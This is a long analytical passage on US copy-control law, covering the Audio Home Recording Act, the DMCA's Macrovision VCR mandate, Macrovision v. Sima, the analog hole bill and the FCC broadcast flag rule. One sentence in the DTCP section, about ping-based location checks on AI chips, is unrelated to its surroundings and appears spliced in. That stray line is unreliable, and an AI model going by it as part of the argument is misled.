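That revival did not last. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* shows no receipts under the Act in the 2021 fiscal year and about $4,000 in 2022, all of it for 2019. In 2022 the Office collected nearly $215 million from cable operators under a different part of copyright law.

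Royalty receipts were also low for reasons unrelated to the definition. They were already weak in the mid-1990s, before the Rio, because digital tape and its rivals failed with consumers. Falling prices reduced the royalty, which was based on price, and people presumably had less reason to copy discs once they could stream music. But the exemption for players like the Rio was expensive for copyright owners. Even at the $1 minimum, a royalty on 32 million iPods would have brought in $32 million, about six times the receipts for 2000, although it would have applied only to players distributed in the United States.

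### A mistake or a concession

There is good evidence that Congress exempted computers on purpose. According to the Senate committee's report, which Edwards quotes, the drafters dropped "phonorecord" after consulting the computer and telecommunications industries, because the term might include technology that nobody intended to regulate. A House report adds that the bill does not cover general-purpose computers. In the Rio case, Diamond produced a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, who said the computer industry would have fought the bill if it had not exempted computers. Diamond had an interest in that account, but the committee reports, which date from 1992, support it.

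The computer industry later gave its reasons in a brief supporting the car companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2019) and six other groups wrote that computer makers feared that checking incoming data for copy markers would slow their machines, and did not want the Commerce Secretary to have a say in their designs. They also needed a deal less than the DAT makers did, because their products were already on sale.

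The Rio's exemption is less clearly deliberate than the one for computers. The primary-purpose test alone would have protected personal computers, but probably not a portable player that did little except play music. The Rio was exempt because of the separate rule about what else was on the disk it copied from. The Senate committee had wanted definitions that would accommodate new kinds of digital audio recorder, and portable MP3 players were not on the market in 1992. O'Scannlain's remark that Congress designed the loophole fairly describes the computer exemption, but it seems a stretch for a dedicated music player.

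So the exemption for computers was a concession, and its effect on later music equipment was largely an accident of wording. The AARC may have been right that nobody thought hard about the word "another", but a court could not rewrite the definition for that reason, especially when the parties had negotiated the text so closely.

### Whether a wider definition would have worked

A modest change to the definition could have covered the Rio and the in-car recorders while still exempting computers. It would have produced royalties but done little to limit copying. SCMS lets a recorder copy music that carries no codes, so a Rio with SCMS would have accepted every unmarked MP3 file. O'Scannlain pointed out that it would also have marked the file as an original, which would have let other machines copy it, whereas the actual Rio could not pass its files on at all.

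Congress would have had to regulate computers to make the control effective, because the markers disappeared there. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a computer would then have to search all incoming data for a marker. The search could slow the computer down and would not work on encrypted internet traffic unless the computer defeated the encryption. The requirement would also block lawful copies of copies, including those of works in the public domain. A manufacturer that guessed wrongly about whether its product was covered would risk the Act's damages on every machine it sold.

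The brief was advocacy, and it gives no measurements of the slowdown. A narrower rule, requiring computers to check for markers only when reading music from a disc, would have slowed them less. But the owner of a general-purpose computer can install software that ignores the markers, so the law would also have had to restrict what software people could run. That makes the objection to covering computers strong even without the claims about speed.

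The royalty was easier to extend to computers than the copy control, because the royalty did not require a machine to detect anything. The Digital Justice Foundation, which supported the AARC, argued that covering computers would benefit consumers by giving them the Act's immunity for at most $8 a machine. The industry groups replied that fair use already protected most private copying and that the foundation had ignored the cost of the copy control, which the Act required along with the royalty.

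European countries have mostly separated the two. Germany introduced a levy on copying equipment in 1965, and most members of the European Union now use levies to compensate copyright owners for private copying. Defining the equipment is still a problem, though. The industry groups' brief describes extensive litigation over whether levies apply to computers and other multipurpose devices, and at what rate. Finland replaced its levy with a government fund in 2014, partly because its parliament concluded that the list of products covered was too tied to particular technologies to last.

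The American Act did not let the Commerce Secretary add new consumer devices, so its list of products was hard to keep current. Edwards acknowledged that Congress would probably have debated the issue on different terms in 2002 than in 1992, but he wrote that the AARC would have to persuade Congress if it wanted a different law.

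## The Macrovision requirement for video recorders

The Audio Home Recording Act had little effect on music copying once people did most of it on machines that its definitions didn't cover. Congress next required a copy control in the DMCA in 1998, for a much narrower group of machines. Section 1201(k) applies only to analog video cassette recorders (VCRs), such as VHS machines, and requires them to respond to signals that the company Macrovision already licensed to film studios.

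The film industry had asked for a different control in 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the industry wanted every recorder to contain a device that would read a marker on a film cassette and interrupt the picture every 30 seconds if the owner tried to copy the film. James Fifield, who ran the home-video company CBS/Fox, gave the usual reason for requiring such controls by law, which is that a manufacturer would lose customers if it installed the device and its rivals did not.

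From 1985, Macrovision sold studios a signal that spoiled copies made on ordinary video recorders, so manufacturers did not have to install anything.

### How the signals spoil a copy

In an analog television with a picture tube, an electron beam draws the picture line by line from top to bottom, then needs a moment to return to the top. The part of the signal sent during that moment, called the vertical blanking interval, contains no visible picture, and Macrovision puts extra pulses there.

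A video recorder has an automatic gain control (AGC) circuit, which strengthens a weak signal and reduces a strong one so that the tape receives a steady level. It measures the level at reference points outside the visible picture. Macrovision's pulses make the signal seem stronger than it is, so the circuit turns the whole signal down, including the picture. Macrovision's sales brochure *It Only Takes One VCR To Make Illegal Copies* (1997) lists the results: dim or noisy pictures, lost colour, and tearing, in which parts of the image slip out of line. Most televisions respond differently to the pulses and show the original film normally.

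A second technique, Colorstripe, alters some of the short reference bursts in an analog colour signal that help equipment interpret the colours correctly. The change disrupts a recorder's colour circuit but not a television, so the copy has distracting lines across the picture. Colorstripe comes in a two-line version and a stronger four-line version.

On a VHS cassette, these signals are part of the recording. Companies that duplicated films added the pulses by running the video through a Macrovision processor box. A DVD stores digital data rather than an analog signal, so the player has to add the signals. The studio asks the company preparing the disc to set "trigger bits", which control which signals the player's chip adds when it converts the digital video to analog. According to *Analog Protection System* (2003), a Macrovision presentation to an industry group, a value of 1 adds the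 AGC pulses alone, 2 adds the pulses and two-line Colorstripe, and 3 adds the pulses and four-line Colorstripe. Cable and satellite companies can send the same bits to a customer's set-top box.

### Why a better circuit would have ended the protection

Macrovision's signals make a VCR's gain circuit malfunction, so the VCR does not have to recognise them, whereas an SCMS recorder has to read a marker and respond to it. This let Macrovision protect films from being copied on machines that people already owned. According to the company's brochure, the signals affected about 95 per cent of the more than 400 million VCRs in homes worldwide. That figure comes from the seller, but the studios evidently found the system useful, since every major Hollywood studio used it and duplicators had put it on more than 1.8 billion cassettes.

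The protection depended on a weakness in recorders that manufacturers could remove. A VCR can record a television picture without reacting to those pulses. Band (2006), a lawyer for technology and library groups, wrote in *Brief Amici Curiae of Computer & Communications Industry Association* that manufacturers could easily redesign their recorders to avoid the problem, and that many recorders had ignored the signals before Congress acted. Band was arguing against Macrovision, but the company's own figure implies that about one recorder in twenty was already immune. Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to improve the circuit, since a machine that made good copies of rented films would attract buyers. As people replaced their old recorders, the protection could have gradually become ineffective without anyone breaking the law.

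Macrovision first addressed this risk through contracts. The two encryption systems then used for DVDs required its technology on players' analog outputs, so player manufacturers needed a licence from Macrovision. The standard licence also required VCRs made or sold in the United States to respond to Macrovision's signals. A company that made VCRs but no DVD players presumably had less reason to sign. Section 1201(k) applied the requirement to everyone, whether or not they had signed a licence.

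### What section 1201(k) requires

Congress gave manufacturers 18 months from 28 October 1998, so the main duty began on 28 April 2000. The U.S. Code's *Circumvention of copyright protection systems* sets out the duty for each format.

| Type of analog recorder | Must respond to the AGC signals? |
|---|---|
| VHS recorder | Yes |
| 8mm camcorder | Yes, but not for video coming through its own lens |
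| Beta recorder | Only once US sales reach 1,000 in a calendar year |
| 8mm recorder without a camera | Only once US sales reach 20,000 in a calendar year |
| Any other analog cassette recorder that takes an NTSC signal, the American television standard | Yes |

The sales thresholds exempted makers of machines that sold in small numbers, while the rule in the last row prevented companies from avoiding the law by inventing another analog cassette format. An ordinary VCR with the old weakness needed no new parts, because producing a badly degraded copy is enough to comply.

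A separate rule took effect immediately, presumably to stop makers from using the 18 months to redesign their recorders. If a model of VHS or 8mm recorder already responded to the AGC signals, its maker could not modify it to stop responding. The same rule applied to four-line Colorstripe, except on 8mm camcorders. Existing manufacturers did not have to add a Colorstripe response to models that had never had one, but a company new to making VHS or 8mm recorders had to include it from its first model. Congress did not require any response to two-line Colorstripe.

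The section exempts professional recorders. It also exempts second-hand recorders, unless someone has since altered their design in breach of this rule. The second-hand exemption does not cover a dealer's old stock that has never been sold.

The law also limits when studios and broadcasters may use the signals.

| Source of the programme | May they block a home copy? | May they block a copy of that copy? |
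|---|---|---|
| Prerecorded cassette or disc | Yes | Yes |
| Pay-per-view programme | Yes | Yes |
| Subscription channel | No | Yes |
| Free broadcast | No | No |

These limits preserve the time-shifting that the Supreme Court protected in the Betamax case. Viewers can record a programme from free television or a subscription channel to watch later, but they can't make a usable VCR copy of a rented film that carries the signals. A broadcaster or studio that uses the signals outside the limits can face damages under the DMCA, so the section restricts copyright owners as well as manufacturers. The SCMS rules ban encoding false information but don't limit which recordings a company may protect.

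### One company's technology in federal law

Section 1201(k) refers only to "automatic gain control copy control technology" and "colorstripe copy control technology", without naming Macrovision. But the company held patents on parts of both, so in practice Congress had required one supplier's technology.

Section 1201(k) was in neither the House nor the Senate version of the DMCA. Hatch (1998), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, explained to the Senate that the conference committee added it after film studios and electronics manufacturers reached an agreement. Macrovision's technology was a practical choice because most commercial film cassettes already carried it and most recorders already reacted to it. A new standard would have taken years to develop and left those cassettes unprotected.

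Even so, Congress was giving Macrovision considerable power. Manufacturers might need its permission to build a product that met the legal requirement, and the company could have charged heavily for it. Hatch therefore put a letter from Macrovision's president, William Krepick, into the record. Krepick promised licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", with these specific commitments:

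- Makers of the consumer VCRs and camcorders covered by the law would receive royalty-free licences for devices that played or responded to protected prerecorded films.
- Other manufacturers whose devices handled the signals in those circumstances would pay modest fees, starting with about $25,000 and then smaller annual amounts.
- Makers of set-top boxes and similar products would receive reasonable terms, which could include royalties.
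- Macrovision would drop its contractual demand that VCRs respond, since the statute now covered it.
- The company would change the technology only after the industries had agreed, and would cooperate with a joint forum on compatibility problems.

Congress thus obtained a free licence for the manufacturers it was regulating and some protection against surprise changes. But section 1201(k) contains none of these terms, and Krepick's letter protects manufacturers less than a price limit or a right to a licence in the Act would have.

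Despite the free licence, studios paid Macrovision for each disc, and other manufacturers could owe fees. A rival with a cheaper signal was at a disadvantage because VCR makers had no legal duty to make their machines respond to it. Macrovision's chief executive, John Ryan, welcomed the legislation. In the company's announcement, carried by DVD Review as *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard*, he said it recognised Macrovision's technology as the industry standard for DVDs and other new digital media as well as cassettes.

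Naming an existing technology also preserved its faults. Krepick told Congress that manufacturers had satisfied themselves that the signals caused no display problems. By 2006, according to Band, Macrovision conceded that the signals affected the picture on some televisions in certain circumstances. Band added that they could cause distortion when a set enlarged the picture for a high-definition screen or shrank it into a corner, both of which had become more common since 1998. The committee had anticipated some such problems and said that makers and repairers could adjust products to fix them without breaking the DMCA, though they still could not sell a VCR whose gain circuit ignored the pulses.

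### The promise of no other mandates

Manufacturers feared that the DMCA would force them to make devices that respond to every copy control a studio might invent. Section 1201(c)(3) was meant to reassure them that it would not, but its "so long as" clause, which excludes circumvention devices, made some of them more anxious. A court might decide that a product that ignored a copy-control signal was a circumvention device, in which case the section would not protect its manufacturer.

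The House Commerce Committee deleted the "so long as" clause for this reason. The final negotiators restored it, but section 1201(k) gave it a definite purpose. Selling a VCR that does not comply with section 1201(k) counts as a breach of the ban on devices that defeat copy controls, so section 1201(c)(3) does not protect such a VCR. A manufacturer of other equipment can still ignore a signal unless the product breaks one of the circumvention bans for a different reason.

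Senator John Ashcroft, who had written the original no-mandate amendment, called the result "a single, very limited, and carefully defined mandate" (Congressional Record, *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, 1998). Representative Scott Klug, who had helped persuade the House committee to delete the clause, gave much the same explanation in the House.

Several legislators also tried to stop anyone from using the requirement as a model. Hatch said it applied only to analog technology. Senator Patrick Leahy said Congress should generally not set technology-specific rules. Representative Bob Goodlatte, in remarks in the Congressional Record for the House debate, agreed that the requirement set no precedent, though he thought Congress might later need to consider protecting films in digital form.

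These statements had limited force. While discussing what government should do about digital copying at a 2002 U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Ernest Hollings cited the VCR rule as an earlier case of Congress requiring a technology. Within a few years, a lawsuit tested whether the DMCA already restricted digital products that removed Macrovision's signals.

### Macrovision v. Sima

Sima Products sold boxes called CopyThis! and GoDVD that could connect a DVD player to a recorder. A box converted the player's analog signal to digital form, which removed the Macrovision pulses, and could then convert it back to a clean analog signal. The customer could record the result on videotape or another device. The copies were about as good as a VHS tape and had no DVD menus. Copying a disc required playing it all the way through.

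The pulses disappeared because a digital converter ignores the blanking interval, which a digital display does not need, so Sima did not have to find and delete them. Sima argued that its products were for making backup copies of DVDs and transferring films and home videos between formats. Some models also adjusted colour or converted between American and European television standards.

Macrovision sued in June 2005 under the DMCA and two patents. The patents covered methods of defeating its own copy protection, so the company could also use patent law against sellers of devices that used those methods.

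In *Macrovision v. Sima Products Corp*, Owen (2006), a federal judge in New York, ordered Sima on 20 April to stop selling seven products while the case continued. He relied on three main facts. Philips, which made the chips in Sima's boxes, also sold a version licensed by Macrovision that recognised the signals and did not let users defeat them. Sima had not argued that its products' other features required it to remove the protection. Sima had also advertised on its website that the boxes could defeat copy protection. Sima argued that its customers were making fair use of the films, but Owen held that the DMCA has no fair-use exception for companies selling such devices. He required Macrovision to post a $100,000 bond.

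Owen had relied on the ban that protects controls on *access* to a work, but Sima pointed out that anyone can watch a DVD with Macrovision's signals on it. In May Owen agreed that he had erred and based the ruling on section 1201(b) instead, which protects controls on *copying*. Sima also argued that the signals did not "effectively" protect copyright, as that section requires. Owen answered that they hindered videotape copying in normal use, and asked why Sima would need to make devices to circumvent them if they were ineffective.

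The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that if removing the pulses during digital conversion was circumvention, makers of digital video products would have to detect and preserve a signal designed for analog recorders. The anti-circumvention ban would then operate as a device mandate, although Congress had limited its mandate to analog machines. EFF joined library groups and electronics trade associations in Band's brief to the appeals court. Two of those associations were not neutral, because Sima was a member.

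Band mainly argued that Macrovision's signals act on a VCR but are only a "flag" to a digital device. The device can look for the flag or ignore it, and section 1201(c)(3) lets manufacturers choose to ignore it. He pointed out that Congress was then debating whether to make television receivers obey the broadcast flag, which would have been unnecessary if the DMCA already required devices to respond to such markers. He added that the United States had written the same no-mandate principle into at least seven trade agreements.

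Band also objected to calling the protection effective. It worked on VCRs only because section 1201(k) prevented manufacturers from correcting their circuits, and it did not stop digital recorders. He compared this to a house with a locked back door and an open front door, an analogy borrowed from an earlier appeals court decision. Someone who walks through the front door does not circumvent the lock at the back. He argued that, on Owen's reasoning, even a library copier that turns pages automatically might be unlawful, because it overcomes the difficulty of copying a bound book.

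Macrovision replied that section 1201 does not distinguish between "active" measures and "passive" signals. That was a fair reading of the definition, which counts a measure as effective if it "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" copying in its ordinary operation. Macrovision's pulses did that on most VCRs. The comparison with the page-turning copier also seems weak, since publishers bind books so that people can read them.

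Band's point about section 1201(c)(3) is harder to answer. The provision expressly covers the "selection of parts and components", yet Owen counted Sima's failure to choose the licensed chip against the company and did not discuss the provision in either of his orders. If a company must choose the chip that recognises a signal, it effectively has a duty to respond to that signal.

A court could have ruled against Sima on narrower grounds. The company had promoted its boxes for defeating copy protection, and the boxes could turn the digital video back into a clean analog signal that a VCR could record. A court could have treated that as circumvention without requiring every maker of digital converters to look for Macrovision's pulses. Sima and Macrovision settled before the appeals court could consider this. According to EFF, the settlement left open whether Macrovision's signals qualify for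 DMCA protection.

### The analog hole bill

The Sima ruling could help studios against a company that marketed its products for copying films, but it did not clearly require every digital recorder to respond to a copy control. This mattered to studios because the analog hole had become more damaging. People could digitise the analog output of a DVD player or cable box and send the copy over the internet. It lost a little quality during conversion, but every later digital copy was identical to it.

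Some digital recorders already detected Macrovision's pulses and either blocked recording or added the pulses again on playback, but others did not. The Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005 would have required all manufacturers to build devices that respond to a different marker, CGMS-A. Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'* explains that CGMS-A puts digital flags in the same non-visible part of the signal to indicate whether a device may record or transfer the programme. Unlike Macrovision's pulses, these flags have no effect on a recorder that was not designed to read them, so the system needed much wider cooperation.

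The television company HBO supported the bill. Its technology chief, Bob Zitter, wanted a "level playing field" because Sony, Toshiba, Philips and others already used CGMS-A while some competitors did not. He blamed the analog hole for every clip of *The Sopranos* online, which was probably an exaggeration, because people could also copy DVDs with decryption software.

Film studios had a better argument about the gap in the law. Chris Cookson, a Warner Bros. executive, told the Senate that people could defeat digital protection either by decrypting a DVD with a circumvention tool such as DeCSS, which he described as a conscious and wilful act, or by recording an analog output, which requires no such tool (Cookson, 2006). At the same hearing, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Analog Hole* (2006), Dan Glickman of the Motion Picture Association of America estimated that piracy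 cost its members $6.1 billion a year, including $1 billion to $1.5 billion from non-commercial copying for family and friends. These were the industry's own estimates, and they did not isolate copying through the analog hole.

Neuros Technology, which made recorders that digitised analog video, opposed the bill because it expected the requirement to make its products illegal. Its chief executive, Joe Born, said that most customers were not pirates and that serious pirates already had much better tools, which the DMCA prohibited. Scientific Atlanta, a set-top box maker, had adopted CGMS-A, but its technical director, Bill Wall, said that it "keeps honest people honest" and that a pirate could build a recorder that ignored it. A mandate would have stopped reputable companies from selling such recorders, but a determined pirate could still have made one. The cable industry's trade association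 took no side.

The bill went to a House subcommittee and got no further before that Congress ended. The studios and manufacturers had reached an agreement before Congress passed the VCR rule, but this time they had not. Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate committee, had brought the parties together earlier that June to look for a compromise. He said he preferred a private solution because legislation is "full of unintended consequences". Leahy worried that technology would move faster than any law.

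The bill was also much more ambitious than section 1201(k), which had mostly required VCR makers to keep an existing weakness. The bill would have made companies add a detector to products that worked well without one. Its benefits would have depended on whether a large and changing group of manufacturers complied, including small ones like Neuros that had not been part of any earlier deal.

### What the requirement governs now

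Manufacturers no longer make consumer video cassette recorders, so the main duty now applies to almost nothing. It would still apply to a company that started making VHS recorders again, even if the new machines used modern parts that could easily ignore the pulses. The duty has no expiry date and does not depend on Macrovision's patents remaining in force.

The Macrovision requirement does not cover the digital converters people now use to copy old tapes to a computer. However, the dispute in Sima leaves some doubt about whether removing Macrovision's signals could break the anti-circumvention ban.

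In practice, the limits on studios and broadcasters may have outlasted those on manufacturers. Macrovision's signals spread to newer players through private licences. *Macrovision's ACP Technology Selected To Protect Next-Generation DVDs By AACS Industry Consortium* (Widescreen Review, 2006) carried the company's announcement that the licensing body for Blu-ray and HD DVD had made Macrovision's analog protection part of their specification. Anyone who uses the signals on an analog output to limit home copying must follow the 1998 rules about which programmes may carry them, whether or not the viewer owns a VCR.

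## What the FCC's broadcast flag rule required

The licences that put copy controls into DVD players worked because manufacturers needed the decryption keys. Studios had no such leverage over makers of television receivers, because American stations broadcast their programmes unencrypted and a company can build a working receiver without obtaining a key or agreeing to licence terms. A station could add a marker meaning "do not redistribute", but the DMCA did not oblige manufacturers to respond to it.

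The lack of protection for broadcasts mattered more as stations moved to digital transmission. A digital receiver turned the broadcast into data, which the owner could post on the internet. Cable and satellite companies encrypted their channels and could therefore control what set-top boxes did with them. Studios warned that they would keep their most valuable programmes for those services unless broadcasts were protected too.

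### The Hollings bill

Senator Ernest Hollings tried to deal with this problem and most other digital copying in a single law. His *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 21 March 2002, would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" that lacked a standard security technology. The definition covered hardware or software that copied copyrighted works in digital form, played or displayed them, or retrieved them for another device to play. It therefore included personal computers, which the Audio Home Recording Act had exempted, and media player programs.

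The bill gave manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups up to a year to agree on a standard, which the FCC would then turn into regulations. If they failed to agree, the FCC would have about 13 months to write the standard itself. The threat of an FCC-written standard was stronger for manufacturers than for copyright owners, because devices would have to contain a control either way.

The standard had to resist attack, work on many kinds of device and not cost too much. Any software in it had to be based on open source code, which anyone may read and modify. But another section banned people from knowingly altering the security technology in a device, which would have removed much of the point of open source. USENIX's *S. 2048*, a lecture slide about the bill, lists open-source players and general-purpose computers as likely to be illegal.

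The day after Hollings introduced the bill, CCIA (2002), the computer industry's trade association, predicted that it would freeze innovation without preventing illegal copying. The bill never got out of committee. Congress had passed the 1992 and 1998 mandates after the affected industries reached agreements, but Hollings had no such agreement because, according to the bill's findings, competing business interests had prevented one. His bill also covered computers, which gave the computer industry good reason to oppose it.

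### The working group

A narrower plan was already under way when Hollings introduced his bill. In November 2001, more than 80 representatives of film, electronics, computer, cable and broadcasting companies began meeting as the Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup. According to Welborn's (2005) report for Congress, *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, anyone except the press could join. The MPAA, the film studios' trade association, said the group grew out of its long negotiations with the "5C" companies: Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba. They had developed Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP), an encryption system for sending video between devices.

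The group's chairs published their final report on 3 June 2002. Participants had agreed on the technical form of the marker, which would trigger the mandate, and the Advanced Television Systems Committee, an engineering standards body, had included the marker in its standard. But when the FCC (2002) opened a proceeding, it noted that participants had not agreed on what receivers must do, how secure receivers must be, how to enforce the rules or how to approve technologies.

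Even the extent of agreement was in dispute. Three television makers, Philips, Thomson and Zenith (2002), complained that a draft of the report "systematically overstates" it. Next TV's *Copy-protection report issued* quoted a spokesman for Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House committee handling the issue, as surprised by the number of dissenting opinions in a supposed consensus document. EFF, which wrote one of those opinions, said in its *FNPRM Comments* that it had attended every meeting.

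### What the FCC adopted

On 4 November 2003 the FCC settled most of these questions itself. *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) started from a joint proposal by the MPAA and the 5C companies, but changed or rejected several parts. Manufacturers were to comply from 1 July 2005, but a federal court overturned the rule eight weeks earlier, so the restrictions on receivers never came into force.

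The FCC considered two alternatives to the flag, encryption and watermarks. Encrypting broadcasts would have been more secure, but owners of existing digital sets would have needed new equipment to keep watching. An encryption system would also have taken time to develop and approve, and meanwhile people would have bought more receivers without it. Watermarks, which are hidden in the picture itself, can survive conversion to analog, but the FCC thought they were not ready. The flag could come into use quickly, and existing sets would keep working.

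Electronics and computer trade groups argued that section 1201(c)(3) of the DMCA prohibited this kind of mandate. The FCC answered that the provision begins "nothing in this section", so it limits only what section 1201 requires and does not stop the government from imposing a mandate in another way. That reading is natural, but it gave manufacturers less protection than they had hoped for from the 1998 law.

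The rule covered products with a demodulator, the component that turns a digital television signal into a stream of data. These included televisions, recorders and computers with television tuners. The FCC included computers because it thought arbitrarily exempting some types of product would defeat the system. The rule exempted products made solely for export and those made before it took effect.

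A chip company could sell a demodulator on its own only if the buyer had promised in writing to use it in compliant products or to sell it only to others who had made the same promise. Buyers had to file these promises with the FCC, which would let the public inspect them.

The rule did not cover DVD players, digital video recorders and computers without digital tuners, according to TV Technology's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* (2003). It still affected their makers, because a device without a tuner could get a flagged programme in full digital quality only from a covered receiver, which had to protect the programme before passing it on. A company would usually need a licence for the protection technology to make a product that could accept the protected programme. The mandate on receivers thus gave studios some of the leverage over other devices that encryption had given them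 with DVDs.

### A programme's path through the receiver

Stations could choose which programmes to flag. The FCC saw no need to make the flag compulsory, because stations and studios already had strong reasons to use it. It also refused to bar stations from flagging news or public-domain works, since it did not want to decide which programmes deserved protection. Two commissioners, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, dissented on this point. Copps objected that a station could restrict even a broadcast of a government meeting.

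The flag was a 16-bit code, according to Bagley and Brown's *The Broadcast Flag*. It travelled in the tables of data that accompany a digital broadcast and describe its contents, while the programme itself remained unencrypted. A receiver could look for the flag in either of two tables, and the rule did not restrict the programme if the receiver found no flag. A receiver that did not check had to apply almost the same restrictions as it would to a flagged programme, so a manufacturer gained nothing by leaving out the detector.

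The FCC listed the ways in which a flagged programme could leave the receiver or become a recording.

| Output or recording | Condition |
|---|---|
| Analog output | None |
| Digital television signal sent to another tuner | The flag must remain in both tables |
| Protected digital output | The FCC must have approved the protection technology |
| Digital link to a device that the receiver controls | The receiver must have sole control over access, for example through encryption |
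| Unprotected digital display output on a computer | No more than 350,000 pixels per frame and 30 frames per second |
| Digital recording | Only the original receiver can play it, or the FCC must have approved the recording method |

The limit of 350,000 pixels is about a sixth of the pixel count of the most detailed high-definition broadcasts. It was a concession to people whose computer displays had no protected input. The rule applied the limit only to output to those displays, although Bagley and Brown describe it as a limit on home recordings. A recording could keep full resolution if it met the last condition in the table.

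The FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004) describes how a receiver sends a flagged programme to a second television using DTCP. The two devices exchange keys so that the receiver can verify that the television is also a DTCP product. The receiver then encrypts the programme and labels it with a code that permits unlimited copying as long as every copy stays protected. The television decrypts the programme and must handle it as the DTCP licence requires. If the television has no tuner of its own, its maker's duty comes from that contract rather than from the FCC's rule.

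DTCP also limited how far the programme could travel. One source could supply at most 34 devices. On a home network, the data could pass through no more than three routers, and a signal had to make the round trip between devices within 7 milliseconds. This time limit excluded many ordinary internet connections, which had longer delays, but a fast reply did not prove that both devices were in the same house, because light covers about 2,100 kilometres in 7 milliseconds. The proposed ping-based location checks on AI chips also use timing to limit how far away a device can be.

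If someone copied a device's secret key into other products, DTCP's licensing body could add the device to a revocation list. Other devices would receive the list with new programmes or from newer products, and would then refuse to exchange protected programmes with any device on it.

### One household under the rule

Adelstein gave the example of parents who want to email relatives a local news clip of their child receiving an award. Suppose the rule had taken effect and the station had flagged the news. The family has a new high-definition recorder and a second television, both with DTCP. It also has an old DVD player, a VHS recorder and a laptop without a television tuner.

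| What the family wants to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record the news to watch later | Possible | The recorder can make a copy that only it can play |
| Watch the recording on the second television | Possible in high definition | Both devices use DTCP |
| Copy the recording to VHS | Possible at lower quality | The rule does not restrict analog outputs |
| Make a digital copy on DVD for the old player | Not possible | The old player cannot play a protected disc |
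| Email a digital clip straight from the recorder | Not possible | No approved technology protects email |
| Convert the analog output to a new file on the laptop and email that | Possible with suitable equipment | The laptop has no tuner, so the rule does not cover it, and the new file has no flag |

The FCC emphasised that people could still make as many copies as they liked, but the flag limited where those copies could go and which machines could play them. The FCC conceded the problem with old DVD players but considered it a narrow one. It also said that people could send programmes over the internet once adequate protection existed. Until then, Welborn pointed out, a student could not email herself a project containing flagged video. The FCC considered defining a "personal digital network environment" within which people could move programmes freely, but postponed the decision.

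The family's second television worked because it used the same technology as the recorder. Bagley and Brown noted that most of the systems the FCC later approved were not interchangeable. In their example, someone records a programme on a Sony machine with a Panasonic television, edits it on a Dell computer and watches it on an iPod. This was lawful and possible at the time, but they concluded it would not be possible with protected digital programmes. A household that bought equipment from several companies could therefore lose more than the table shows.

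### Ordinary users and expert attackers

The limits on outputs and recordings were the compliance rules, which determine what a device may do with protected content. The FCC also needed robustness rules, which determine how hard it must be to defeat the control inside the device. Without them, a manufacturer could have complied by adding a restriction that owners could turn off in a menu.

The MPAA and the 5C companies proposed detailed requirements to ensure that devices could withstand tampering by experts. The requirements covered how manufacturers built receivers, how video travelled inside them and what manufacturers had to do if a secure design later became insecure. A coalition of computer and software companies replied that manufacturers should have to guard only against ordinary users.

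The FCC agreed with the coalition and required a reasonable method that could not be defeated merely by "an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment". These tools included screwdrivers, soldering irons and more specialised products that were widely available at a reasonable price, such as devices for rewriting memory chips and software for analysing programs. Manufacturers could provide stronger protection, and anyone who thought a product was too weak could complain to the FCC.

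The standard did not require the control to withstand experts, even those using cheap tools, or people with rare or expensive laboratory equipment. Nor did the control have to withstand ordinary users with a tool made specifically to defeat it, although the DMCA might prohibit selling them one. The combination of tools and skill was slightly odd, since few people who can use a program analyser are ordinary users. In practice, the standard probably depended on whether an amateur could defeat the control by following simple instructions.

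The lower standard reduced the burden on manufacturers and matched the MPAA's stated purpose. The studios wanted a "speed bump" that would stop most people from redistributing programmes, not an unbreakable system. But the lower standard also made it more likely that someone would get an unprotected copy onto the internet.

### Who approved the technologies

The compliance rules depended on a list of approved technologies, so whoever controlled the list could decide which products worked together. The MPAA and the 5C companies proposed four ways for a technology to qualify:

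- Three major studios or broadcasting groups, including at least two studios, used or approved it.
- Two major studios used or approved it, and ten major device makers had licensed it.
- It was at least as effective as a technology already on the list.
- The licence for an approved technology named it as acceptable.

The MPAA called this approval by the market. Consumer groups objected to giving copyright owners the leading role, while many manufacturers wanted objective technical tests that they could certify they had passed. The FCC worried about giving one industry too much control. It thought the third route would not solve the problem, because a new system would have to match those approved by the other routes.

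The FCC therefore made the decisions itself under an interim procedure. A technology's owner submitted an explanation of how it worked, an analysis of its security and, if it was offered publicly, its licence terms. Opponents had 20 days to object, and the owner had 10 days to reply. The FCC expected to decide within another 90 days. It would consider security, how widely people could redistribute programmes, compatibility with other systems and whether the technology accommodated ordinary viewing. It could also consider licence fees and the ability to disable compromised devices.

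The FCC was to weigh these factors without a fixed threshold for approval, which gave it flexibility but made it harder for a company to predict whether its design would qualify. Copps and Adelstein also objected that the list did not mention privacy, even though a protection system might record what people watched.

In August 2004 the FCC approved all 13 technologies submitted in the first round. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) listed four versions of Sony's MagicGate recording system among them. The others included DTCP, Microsoft's and RealNetworks' rights-management systems, and TiVoGuard, from the digital recorder company TiVo. TWICE, a trade publication, reported that the FCC approved each system separately for particular types of connection and recording medium, not for every use.

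The studios objected most strongly to TiVoGuard. It would let customers send programmes over the internet to up to ten other TiVo units on the same account, according to TV Technology's *TiVo wins FCC OK for users to share programs*. DTCP was designed to keep programmes within the home, but TiVo limited sharing by account. Sony's film company was among the studios that signed the MPAA's *Opposition to the Application of TiVo for Interim Authorization of TiVoGuard*, while Sony, which had helped create DTCP, was seeking approval for its own recording systems.

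After the FCC approved TiVoGuard, the studios asked it to reconsider part of the order. TiVo opposed the request, as did CDT (2004), a civil liberties group, which emphasised that the flag had the narrow goal of preventing indiscriminate redistribution. TiVo's system seems consistent with that goal, since sharing among ten units on one account is far more limited than public file sharing. But the FCC had not defined how much sharing was acceptable, so the studios could argue for a stricter limit.

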